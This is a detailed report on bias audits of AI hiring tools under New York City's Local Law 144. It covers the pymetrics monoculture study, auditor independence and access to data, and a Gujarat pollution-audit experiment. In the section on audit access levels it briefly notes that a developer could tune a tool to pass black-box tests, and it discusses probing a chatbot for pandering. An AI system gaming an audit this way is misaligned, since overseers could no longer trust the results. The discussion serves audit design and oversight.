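The metric is also familiar to employers and their lawyers, who have worked with selection ratios since four federal agencies adopted the 1978 guidelines. They have worked with the audits' sex and race categories for even longer. According to *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026), companies have had to report on their workforces since 1966. But the EEOC is now trying to withdraw the guidelines and end the reporting requirement, so this familiarity may fade.

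The four-fifths rule's familiarity can also mislead, because even the agencies did not treat the rule as conclusive. They allowed smaller gaps to count as adverse impact if they were statistically and practically significant, and larger gaps not to count if they were based on small numbers. The Supreme Court said in 1988 that the rule had been only a rule of thumb for the courts, and Raghavan and Kim show that federal appeals courts have also declined to treat it as decisive.

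Software developers have often overlooked these limits. Watkins and colleagues found that popular fairness toolkits turned the rule into a metric named "disparate impact", although a ratio alone can't settle that legal question, which also depends on the comparison group, the statistical test and the employer's justification. Raghavan and Kim add that the rule becomes more problematic when developers use it as a target, because they can optimise a model for the ratio without examining how well the model works for each group.

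These criticisms apply more to the 0.8 threshold than to New York's law, which doesn't include it. A rough measure can be a reasonable way to decide which tools deserve a closer look, but New York doesn't require that closer look, so for many tools the rough measure is the only one the public will see.

Simplicity also doesn't justify using the median. An auditor who has the scores can use the same division to calculate the ratio at the employer's actual cut-off. If a vendor's customers use different cut-offs, or recruiters work down a ranked list, the auditor could publish the ratios for the top 10%, 25% and 50% of candidates, each with a confidence interval. For the 200 applicants in the first example, the ratio for the top 10% would be 0.33.

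## A vendor's records: bias hidden by combining jobs

An impact ratio calculated at the employer's actual cut-off can still hide a disparity if it combines applicants for different jobs. Suppose groups X and Y each send 100 applicants to each of two jobs, and a tool advances these shares:

| | Group X | Group Y | Impact ratio of the lower group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80% | 50% | 0.625 (Y) |
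| Job 2 | 30% | 60% | 0.50 (X) |
| Both jobs combined | 55% | 55% | 1.00 |

An auditor who saw only the combined figures would report perfect parity, although both jobs fail the four-fifths rule by a wide margin.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in the records of pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants with online games. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

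### How pymetrics screened applicants

Applicants played 12 or 16 short games meant to measure traits such as altruism, planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current staff in the role from random people in pymetrics' database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, 58% of applicants for a position received a recommendation.

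A person at the employer decided whom to interview. The researchers treat "not recommended" as a rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read in full. That assumption is plausible, but the researchers could not observe what recruiters did. Some clients also sorted applicants into three or five tiers instead of two, so the 0.5 cut-off may not match the one an employer used.

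There were good reasons to expect little bias in the results. The games don't collect names or CVs, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model before using it. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers had inspected seven models and confirmed that the company constrained them in training to avoid adverse impact. Bana, an economist at Chapman University, had expected the company to be an example of best practice, according to an interview in Smith (2026), *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*.

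The company shared the data with the researchers under a contract that gave it no veto over their findings. It had 30 days to review a draft and could remove only confidential information. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problems and have the paper describe its efforts. The researchers could not share the data and had to delete it when their access ended on 31 December 2025, so nobody else can check their calculations against the same records unless the company agrees to share them again.

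### All jobs together and each job separately

Across all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest of these rates divided by the highest is 0.90, well above 0.8. The company's researchers had reached the same conclusion in an earlier analysis.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, as the 1978 federal guidelines do for each job. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was also statistically significant. For significance they used a z-test, which compares the gap with the variation that luck would usually produce:

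z = gap between the two groups' rates ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p is the share of applicants in the two groups combined that the tool recommended, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group. A z of at least 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. For job 1 in the example above, p is 0.65 and z is about 4.4. If each group had ten applicants instead of 100, the impact ratio would still be 0.625, but z would be only 1.4 and the job would not count.

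Testing hundreds of positions also produces significant gaps by luck. Even if the tool treated every group alike, 772 tests at the 5% level would produce about 39, in one direction or the other. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the results from least to most likely under luck alone and applies a looser threshold to each successive result. With 772 tests, the first result needs a probability below 0.05 ÷ 772, the second below twice that, and so on. The last result that meets its threshold counts as significant, and so does every result before it. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%. The correction does not account for the researchers choosing the comparison group from the results, by taking whichever group had the highest rate at each position.

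After the correction, 82 of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants showed adverse impact against them (10.6%). For Asian applicants, the figure was 47 of 883 (5.3%). Without the correction, the rates would have been 17.6% and 8.5%. More than half of the 1,746 positions had too little data to test for Black applicants, so Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, is wrong to describe the 10.6% as a share of all the jobs in the dataset.

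The affected positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. If pymetrics had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the top group for each position, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward. A larger share of Black applicants, 30.7%, applied to at least one affected position. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), Stanford HAI's summary of the research, incorrectly gives the 26% share of applications as a share of Black applicants.

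Few positions showed adverse impact by sex alone, 17 against women and one against men. The disparity was larger for combinations of sex and race. About 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, although their overall ratio was 0.803, just high enough to pass.

Grouping similar jobs together was not enough to reveal the problem either. These are the results for Black applicants in the occupations that the researchers could identify, except for legal jobs and a mixed category:

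| Occupation | Overall impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 0.87 | 5 of 34 |
| Business and finance | 0.83 | 16 of 115 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.81 | 8 of 48 |
| Sales | 0.94 | 2 of 64 |
| Office and administrative support | 0.83 | 3 of 41 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.65 | 2 of 8 |
| All positions, including those of unknown occupation | 0.84 | 82 of 772 |

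The overall ratios in this table appear to be averages of the ratios for separate positions, which would explain why the last row has 0.84 instead of 0.90. The overall ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering.

Bana told Smith to imagine a model that selects too many of one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, and said this was "roughly the pattern we found". The results look less symmetrical. If the disadvantaged group often changed from job to job, White applicants would also have faced adverse impact at many positions, but they faced it at only four. It seems more likely that many positions with small gaps diluted the few with large ones when the jobs were combined, perhaps along with some smaller gaps in the opposite direction.

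### What the disparities mean

Nobody knows what caused the gaps, as Jurafsky, another of the researchers, said in an article from Stanford University (2026). Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and people who have experienced poverty may play it differently from those who haven't. The models also learned from employers' existing staff, who may not have been diverse. A fairness check in training can miss such a problem because later applicants may differ from the people in the training data.

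Adverse impact at a position doesn't prove that the employer broke the law. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they could not tell whether the games predicted performance or whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well. Many applicants were also outside the United States. Only 16% listed it as their country, 54% listed no country, and the most common city was London.

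About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, so the researchers expect that they undercounted the people and positions affected. The totals are probably too low, but the ratios at individual positions could be too high or too low, because applicants who disclose their race may score differently from those who don't.

Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment. Marketplace's *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds* mentions a failed attempt to reach pymetrics. Neither company appears to have replied publicly.

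*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) quotes Bana as saying that "the legal exposure sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor". This is not entirely settled, because the judge in the Workday case has ruled that a vendor can be treated as an employer under federal law. But an employer with a ratio of 0.6 for its own position would get little help in court from the vendor's average of 0.9.

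### Why New York's rules allow jobs to be combined

Employers may pool their records even if they hire for different positions. In the worked example in the Department's rules, the auditor puts several employers' records in one table, with a single ratio for each group. An auditor who follows the example exactly would miss any disparity that appears only within individual jobs.

Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to measure adverse impact for each position. This probably doesn't contradict the city's example, although they warn that it may. The Department describes its calculations as a minimum and lets auditors explain the data further, so an auditor could publish both the combined ratio and the separate ones. But an employer has little reason to pay for extra tables that might reveal a problem.

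The rules also don't specify whether models that a vendor trains separately for different clients count as one tool. The pymetrics records contain 555 models. If each were a separate tool, an audit that combined them all would not satisfy the law.

Combining jobs can also create a disparity that exists in no individual job. Suppose a tool advances 80% of applicants for job A and 20% of applicants for job B, regardless of sex. If 90 of 100 men apply for job A and the other 10 for job B, while 10 of 100 women apply for job A and the other 90 for job B, the tool advances 74% of the men and 26% of the women. The combined ratio is 0.35, although the tool advanced men and women at the same rate within each job. Calculating a separate ratio for each job would protect a vendor from this false alarm and expose the disparities that an average hides.

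Their weakness is small sample sizes. Even in this very large dataset, many positions had too few applicants with a recorded race to test, and a small employer might have no testable positions. An auditor could report how many positions had enough data and how many of those showed adverse impact, then give full results for the largest ones, instead of publishing hundreds of unreliable ratios.

The records end just before Local Law 144 took effect in January 2023, so they can't show what, if anything, later audits of pymetrics concealed. BABL AI completed one such audit, *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), a week before enforcement began. Its later *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025) concluded that the bias testing of Harver's platform met BABL AI's criteria, which don't require a ratio above 0.8. Pymetrics nevertheless writes in its summary for candidates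 that the annual audit "ensures that our hiring tools are legally compliant". Passing such an audit can help an employer comply with New York's law, but federal law concerns a tool's effect on hiring for each job.

### People whom the tool rejected every time

The researchers also tracked individuals across applications. About 534,000 people had applied for more than one position. Of the 35,712 who applied for exactly four, 10% were not recommended for any. Only 522 people applied for ten, and 4% of them, or about 21 people, were not recommended for any. The positions were not always at different employers.

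Some people would be this unlucky even if every decision were independent. At the average rejection rate of 42%, about 3% of people who applied four times would be rejected all four times (0.42⁴). The researchers calculated a more precise baseline from each position's rejection rate, and found that repeated rejection was more common than the baseline predicted for every number of applications.

In a few cases, the reason was that two employers used the same model, so a person who applied to both could get the same score twice. Employers shared 42 of the models, but very few people applied to two employers that shared one. More often, different models probably gave similar weight to the same behaviour. They scored the same behaviour because pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days.

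An excess over the baseline doesn't prove that the shared vendor caused it. If some applicants are better suited than others to most of the jobs they apply for, independent employers will also tend to reject the same people. The researchers tried to address this with data from an earlier experiment, in which the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejection in that experiment closely matched the baseline. But the economists had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, so a rejection by one company revealed little about the applicant's chances at the next. Real applicants vary far more, and the comparison can't separate that variation from the effect of a shared vendor.

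A simulation gives a better idea of how far the models agreed. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Each of the 939 people with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But people don't apply for every job, so the researchers drew positions at random from those each person might plausibly have considered, judging by where other applicants to the same positions had also applied. A person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models had decided independently.

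New York's audits can't detect this pattern. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply to the same two employers, and each employer rejects 25 of the men and 25 of the women. Both impact ratios are 1.0, whether the employers reject the same 50 people or have only 25 rejected applicants in common. An auditor would have to link each person's results across employers to tell these cases apart. A vendor that pools its clients' data may be able to do this, but the city asks only for group totals.

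### Whether repeated rejection is a problem in itself

Philosophers disagree about whether it is wrong for many employers to use one algorithm, apart from any discrimination. Kathleen Creel, one of the researchers on the pymetrics study, argues that the practice unfairly excludes people. On Creel's view, an applicant has a real chance only if a human will consider the application. Creel argues that people whom the same software screens out everywhere could reasonably reject the whole system if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people. Creel would prefer that employers add some randomness to their screening.

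In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how many algorithms employers use. A shared algorithm may therefore change who is unemployed, but not how many people are. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and every ranking is equally likely. A given candidate is left without a job in two of six cases if the firms share a ranking and in 12 of 36 if each has its own, so the chance is a third either way.

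They also argue that a screened-out applicant did have a chance at the job, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance at the title when the season began. They accept that reaching a human can bring interview practice or confidence, but consider this a small benefit if it doesn't change who gets the job. On this view, the difference between 25 applications and ten matters much less than it seems, because it concerns who reaches a recruiter rather than who is hired.

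The reply is less convincing about people who keep being rejected. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent job performance, so the same people need not stay at the bottom. But the pymetrics models used only applicants' game results, so an applicant who earned a degree a month after playing would have kept the same results for most of a year.

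Much also depends on whether the algorithm is right. If it correctly identifies people who would do badly in most of these jobs, they would probably struggle with employers that judged them independently too, but if it underrates them, every client repeats the mistake. Hedden and Raghavan take a version of this worry more seriously than the exclusion argument, because employers that never try the candidates an algorithm ranks low will not learn that it was wrong. Checking whether the algorithm is right would require data on job performance, which the pymetrics records lack. Employers could collect some by following Bana's advice, in the interview with Smith, to let a random sample of applicants past the software and see how they do.

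### The case for access to vendors' records

The audits that employers publish would not have been enough for this research, which required individual results from many employers. The vendor pymetrics was unusual in providing them. It has since faced headlines about racial bias that competitors avoided by keeping their records private. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing data.

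They therefore want legislators to consider making access compulsory. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to give researchers access to data. Vendors could object that hiring records contain trade secrets and sensitive personal information. The pymetrics contract suggests both problems are manageable, since it provided for anonymous IDs in place of names, required encryption and let the company remove confidential details before publication. But the contract was voluntary and either side could end it with 30 days' notice, whereas a vendor legally required to give access presumably could not withdraw.

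Even with full access to a vendor's records, no one can calculate impact ratios if the records leave out demographic information such as race. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask applicants for this information, and the researchers fear that their results will make companies less willing to collect it.

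## Interviews with auditors: independence and access to data

Few vendors open their records to outsiders as pymetrics did, so an auditor usually has to negotiate for data. The best evidence of how auditors do this comes from interviews that Groves and colleagues held with 17 people between July 2023 and January 2024. Most carried out audits under Local Law 144 or sold related services, and a few had worked for hiring platforms or in human resources.

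The researchers sent 42 invitations to auditors named in published audits, to their own contacts and to people interviewees recommended. The reported number of interviewees varies. The preprint by Groves and colleagues gives 16 people and says the interviews ended in December 2023. *Code & conduct* (2024), an Ada Lovelace Institute policy paper on the same research, gives 15 interviews with 17 people in one place and 17 interviews with 15 people in another. The published study lists 17 people individually, so that figure is probably right.

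Four of the researchers labelled passages in the transcripts by theme. They merged their initial 102 labels into 16, such as "auditor legitimacy" and "incentives to comply with the law", and two researchers then labelled each interview again. This makes the findings less likely to reflect one person's reading, but the sample still has gaps. Some auditors with published audits did not take part, and the big management consultancies are missing because they were not yet working under this law. The sample also includes no employer that had bought an audit, so the evidence about clients comes from people who sold them services. The interviews can show that a problem occurred, but not how often it did.

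### Four services under one name

Local Law 144 requires only that someone independent calculate the ratios. Groves and colleagues found four kinds of business around that requirement:

1. Preparing a company for an audit, for example by helping it to collect data or selling it software to manage the data.
2. Carrying out the audit and writing the report.
3. Advising the company on how to reduce any disparities.
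4. Certifying that someone has carried out an audit properly.

Many interviewees sold more than one of these services. One consultancy offered both audits and certification, and law firms combined audits with legal advice on compliance. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, many certifiers felt their service was needed because the law requires no action on an audit's results.

The interviewees' qualifications varied as much as their services. They said they were qualified to audit because of their experience in social statistics, software engineering, human resources and occupational psychology. With no official standard to follow, one organisation relied on an international standard for assurance work outside financial auditing and on draft criteria from another organisation in the study.

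### Whether an auditor may advise the client

The interviewees disagreed most about whether auditors should advise their clients. Two who prepared companies for audits argued that an auditor should only give a verdict at one point in time. One of them said that "nothing that an auditor does should be taken as advice", and for this reason both refused to call themselves auditors. An interviewee from a law firm saw no conflict between advising clients and the law's definition of independence. Another interviewee said that an auditor had to work closely with clients to improve their data before a good audit was possible.

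Both positions suit the businesses of those who hold them. The two who wanted auditors to stay out of advisory work sold it themselves, and said it paid better than an audit, which a client buys at most once a year. Their concern is still serious, because an auditor who recommends a change to a tool and then audits the result is judging their own recommendation, and an auditor who hopes to win a larger consulting contract has a reason not to upset the client. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) calls acting as both auditor and consultant a serious conflict of interest.

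The argument for close contact with clients is based on benefits that interviewees reported. One said the audits gave companies a single document describing their AI system and a clearer vocabulary for discussing it, which helped staff outside the technical teams see that they were entitled to a say in how the company used AI. The same interviewee compared the process to the stages of grief. Clients first insisted that they must have sent the wrong data, then despaired, and finally accepted the result. Other interviewees valued the law because it set one standard calculation, which gave people something definite to argue about.

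These are sellers' accounts of what their customers gained, and the study did not measure whether any hiring tool became fairer. A company could also get the same benefits by hiring one firm to put its data in order and another to do the audit, and the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends separating the roles this way.

New York City's rules don't make clear what kinds of advice to a company disqualify an auditor. An auditor who had suggested changes to the model might be disqualified for helping to develop it, but one who had advised on storing applicants' records probably would not be. Many of the auditors interviewed already had a relationship with the companies they audited, and two worried that the fee itself might compromise their independence.

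American law is much stricter with the auditors of public companies. Two interviewees pointed out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars these auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. The act also put them under an oversight board that decides who may audit, investigates misconduct and sets fines. The board holds every registered auditor to common standards, as Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) explain in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. New York has no equivalent of these rules or the board. But even under the federal rules, the client chooses and pays its auditor. Three former heads of the federal securities regulator wanted companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

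Interviewees told Groves and colleagues that employers did a few early audits in-house, reasoning that another department of the same company counted as independent. This is hard to reconcile with the city's ban on auditors who work for the employer. A department that reports to the same chief executive also has an interest in the result.

### Getting the data from the vendor

The calculation is simple, but auditors often struggled to get the data for it. The difficulty starts with the law, which makes the employer responsible for the audit, so the employer hires the auditor. The auditor needs each applicant's sex, race and result from the tool, but the vendor often holds some or all of these records.

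The law does not require vendors to hand over the data that auditors need. Employers and auditors therefore have to persuade vendors, who worry about revealing how their products work or releasing sensitive data. Two interviewees said that non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors had kept them from data they needed. When vendors agree to share data, they often give access only to a limited database or to an interface that answers specific requests. These negotiations make audits take longer.

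One auditor said that getting the vendor to cooperate was one of the biggest obstacles to compliance, and described having to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data. An employer has the most influence over a vendor before it signs a contract, when it can make access for auditors a condition of buying the tool. A large employer can probably insist on this more easily than a small one.

Clients could also be reluctant to share data. One interviewee found some of them "frugal" with it until the first results suggested a problem, after which they provided full access. This suggests that a client whose first results looked good might never have shown the auditor the rest of its data.

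The Ada Lovelace Institute wants audit laws to require companies to provide the data auditors need. It also suggests that vendors could host secure stores of records for customers that have too few of their own. If vendors had a legal duty to share data, no one would need to persuade them, but New York City would find it difficult to impose that duty because its jurisdiction is limited.

### Guessed demographics and chosen records

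Many employers had never recorded applicants' sex or race. Some told their auditors that bias was impossible without this information. A tool can still favour one group through details such as hobbies, schools or gaps in employment, and the disparity is harder to find without demographic records.

The rules forbid auditors to guess missing demographic data, but interviewees told Groves and colleagues that the practice continued. Auditors often inferred sex and race from applicants' names. One auditor described a client that had no data on sex and assumed an even split between men and women, because the national population is about half and half.

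If that client applied the same split to the applicants and to those the tool advanced, the impact ratio had to be 1.0. Suppose a tool advances 200 of 1,000 applicants. Splitting both numbers evenly between men and women gives 100 of 500 for each, regardless of how many of each the tool actually advanced. The interviews were anonymous, so readers can't tell whether the result appeared in a published audit.

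Guessing demographics from names is less crude, but it is especially unreliable in a city as diverse as New York, and its mistakes tend to make disparities look smaller. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.70. An auditor guesses sex correctly for 80% of each group, and the mistakes are unrelated to who advanced. The group labeled men then includes 80 men and 20 women, of whom 47 advanced, and the group labeled women includes 80 women and 20 men, of whom 38 advanced. The measured ratio rises to 0.81 because each group now contains some members of the other.

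The ban on guessing applicants' demographics also has a drawback. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that it can leave even an employer with plenty of records dependent on synthetic data. An audit that used inferred demographics, reported how often the inferences were wrong and corrected for the errors might tell applicants more than one based on synthetic data. But auditors who break the rules by inferring demographics have a strong incentive not to report their error rates.

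Auditors also have considerable freedom to choose which records to include. One told the researchers that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", and blamed the Department for saying almost nothing about sampling. This auditor and others said they would never do so. The experiments on d-hacking show how much the choice of records can change a result, and readers of the published table could not detect that records had been chosen this way.

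### What each level of access would show

An audit of historical data tells the auditor only what the tool did to past applicants. With more access, an auditor could run tests. Casper and colleagues distinguish several levels, and this table applies them to a hiring tool:

| Access | What the auditor receives | What the auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Past records only | Old results, with applicants' sex and race | Impact ratios for those applicants |
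| Black-box | The ability to submit any input and see the output | Whether a score changes when only the name on a résumé changes |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | Whether the tool was nearly undecided about the people it rejected |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and the ability to retrain it | Whether the model has an internal representation of an applicant's sex |
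| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data and the developer's own tests | Whether the developer trained the tool on an unrepresentative group, or knew of a problem |

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, mainly because the evidence then concerns the model that people will use. Training data alone can't provide this, because developers can use the same data to build models that behave very differently. Black-box tests also reveal few trade secrets, cost relatively little, and work on new versions of a tool without being redesigned. They let an auditor try cases that have not yet arisen and so can't appear in historical data.

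Casper and colleagues consider black-box access too limited for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so failing to find a problem is poor evidence that none exists. A developer that knows the test can also adjust the tool's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw.

They give an example that adapts easily to hiring. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. Black-box tests can only collect conversations in which it didn't. With white-box access, the auditor can train a second program to predict a user's politics from the chatbot's internal state. If the program fails, the chatbot probably lacks the information it would need to pander in that way. An auditor could use the same method to test whether a hiring model's internal state reveals applicants' sex, although these methods are still imperfect.

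Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or show whether it followed good practice, and that some audits need more access. So the two positions differ mainly over how much extra cost and risk of leaks is worthwhile.

Neither proposal solves the most pressing problem for the audits New York requires. An auditor with every weight in the model would still need applicants' sex and race to calculate an impact ratio. Deeper access would be more useful afterwards, for finding out why a ratio was low and what to change. Black-box access would help with test data, because an auditor who can submit résumés to the tool has no excuse for using random scores, as LANDED's auditor did.

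Some methods of access could partly address vendors' fears about confidentiality. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces that let an auditor analyze a model without copying it, and secure rooms on the developer's premises. On-site inspection has a precedent in the nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to facilities. Under another proposal, auditors would develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, and the developer would then run the finished tests on the real ones. A vendor could handle applicants' records this way, but someone would have to check that it ran the tests on all the records.

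### Formal criteria for a New York audit

BABL AI tried to supply the missing standard with *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, which divides an audit into 14 criteria: eight on the impact calculation, three on governance and three on risk assessment. The six people who wrote it all work for BABL AI and acknowledge that the company has a commercial interest in the spread of audits.

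The criteria require more than the city does. If a tool selects candidates, the client must test whether differences in selection rates are statistically significant. It must also justify what it counts as a positive outcome, since a ratio based on interviews may differ from one based on job offers. The person responsible for bias must have enough influence to change the product.

The three parts are meant to inform one another. For example, if the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of a ranked list, the auditor should ask whether the impact calculation accounts for who appears on that page. The city's formula uses a scoring rate based on the median, which ignores the first page, so this step could catch a problem that the formula misses.

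BABL AI's most debatable choice is to check the client's testing instead of running the tests itself. The company argues that auditors who ran the tests could not judge their own work impartially, but concedes that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. An auditor who watches a client repeat a calculation can spot an arithmetic mistake, but won't see records that the client removed beforehand. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of the leading AI developers, by contrast, recommends that auditors set their own metrics instead of validating an approach the company has already chosen.

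Published criteria let readers see what an auditor checked, but they don't stop a client from switching to another auditor. BABL AI warns of "opinion shopping", in which companies look for the auditor most likely to approve of them. An auditor with stricter rules than the law requires may lose business to one without them, so auditors have a reason to do only the legal minimum.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

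*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when clients can no longer choose or pay their auditors. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator.

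The system's rules were stricter than New York's. The regulator certified auditors every two years, limited each team to 15 factories, and could decertify those who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements they reported.

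The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories, and placed about half of them at random under a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a few weeks.
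4. In the second year, auditors whose figures were closer to the engineers' figures earned more.

Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at some of the factories under the old system. These are the results for particles in the smoke from boilers, where "just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit:

| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
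| Old system, above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old system, just below the limit | 73% | 19% |
| New system, just below the limit | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system had reported most factories as just within the legal limit when many were well over it. Across all the pollutants, their readings were 29 percentage points more likely than the engineers' to show compliance. The new system cut this gap to about five points. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to better auditors.

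Factories also reduced their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest ones polluted less. These had the most to fear, since the regulator usually reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They suspect that higher pay alone would have done little, because auditors could have kept the money without doing better work. Random assignment alone would have left auditors with too little money to do the work, and checks alone would have left them competing for clients by being lenient. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors.

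Auditors in New York have the same conflict of interest, since they also depend on the client for their fee and for next year's work. Repeating a sample of audits should cost less there than in Gujarat, because a second auditor could recalculate the ratios from the original records without visiting a factory. Without such checks, nobody can tell how many of New York's audits are wrong, and it would be unfair to assume that its auditors are as dishonest as Gujarat's were.

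Other parts of the experiment would be harder to copy in New York. The engineers could measure a factory's smoke themselves, but a second auditor would usually start with the same incomplete records as the first. If the client had removed unfavourable rows, both auditors would get the same wrong answer. To catch this, a checker would need to obtain the records directly from the vendor.

Gujarat's factories also faced a legal limit and a regulator with a record of enforcing it. New York sets no minimum ratio, so an honest audit would put less pressure on an employer to improve its tool, though the employer would still risk a lawsuit or bad publicity. The city also can't assign an auditor to an employer it doesn't know about. Even in Gujarat, about 30% of the factories filed no report in a given year, and the new system didn't significantly change that share. Making auditors more honest likewise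 wouldn't get New York employers to commission audits or post the results.

### Accrediting AI auditors

In 2024, Groves and colleagues proposed a board to oversee AI auditors, like the one for financial auditors, and the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a public register of certified AI auditors. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 international standard that specifies who may audit and certify AI management systems (an organisation's procedures for managing AI). In September 2026, the British government published a toolkit for managing AI risks in the public sector, alongside a roadmap for turning third-party AI assurance into a profession.

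The international standard would address some of the interviewees' complaints because it covers the impartiality of the bodies that issue certificates, but it doesn't specify what evidence an audit must rest on. Certifying an employer's procedures also doesn't measure how its software treats applicants, so a company could hold a valid certificate and still have a low impact ratio.

*Frontier AI Auditing* deals more directly with the relationship between auditor and client. It would require both to disclose their financial ties, set standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. Several firms could work together when no single firm has all the necessary expertise. New York's auditors could do the same, since few are likely to be experts in all three of employment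 law, statistics and software.

Auditing practice elsewhere in AI does not yet meet these proposals. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed published work on auditing whole AI systems and found that most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor. Over half of the documents didn't specify the auditor's role. About two-thirds of the audits were only concepts or proposals, which may partly explain the omission. In American aviation, by contrast, third-party auditors must complete training in a specific quality standard.

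Accreditation could keep unqualified auditors out of New York's market and give the city a way to remove dishonest ones. Gujarat had both safeguards before the experiment began, and its auditors still reported what their clients wanted.

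## The state's review of how the law was enforced

Under Local Law 144, the Department is responsible for acting when an employer's bias audit is missing or defective. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits state and city agencies, published a review of the Department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the reviewers judged the enforcement system "ineffective". Unlike the academics who had searched employers' websites, the reviewers could question officials and read internal records.

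### How the reviewers worked

The fullest summary of the review is *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post by Timko and Schmidt on the blog of DCI Consulting Group. DCI is one of the three busiest auditors under the law, so the state's reviewers may have examined some of DCI's work. Stricter enforcement would also bring DCI customers, and the post ends by inviting readers to contact the firm.

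The reviewers interviewed staff at the Department, the city's Office of Technology and Innovation and its Commission on Human Rights, and read the Department's procedures for handling complaints and investigations. They made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for information and complaints, and went through the online complaint process. They repeated the Department's check of 32 companies. They also searched recent federal discrimination cases and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for vendors or employers that the law might cover.

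These methods gave the reviewers good information about the Department but not about employers. Timko and Schmidt mention no interviews with employers and no inspection of a hiring tool. If a company had published nothing, the reviewers apparently could not tell whether it was breaking the law or not covered by it. The Cornell researchers had the same problem, and *Null Compliance* is named after it.

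### One problem or 17

The 32 companies came from publications by Cornell and the ACLU, and all of them had posted a bias audit. The Department found one problem among them. The state's reviewers looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

Timko and Schmidt sort the possible violations into four subjects: the quality of the bias audit, the auditor's independence, the data and methods, and public posting. They don't list the individual cases. Under the city's rules, such violations could include hiring an auditor who had helped develop the tool, using test data without explaining why, or leaving out the number of applicants whose race was unknown.

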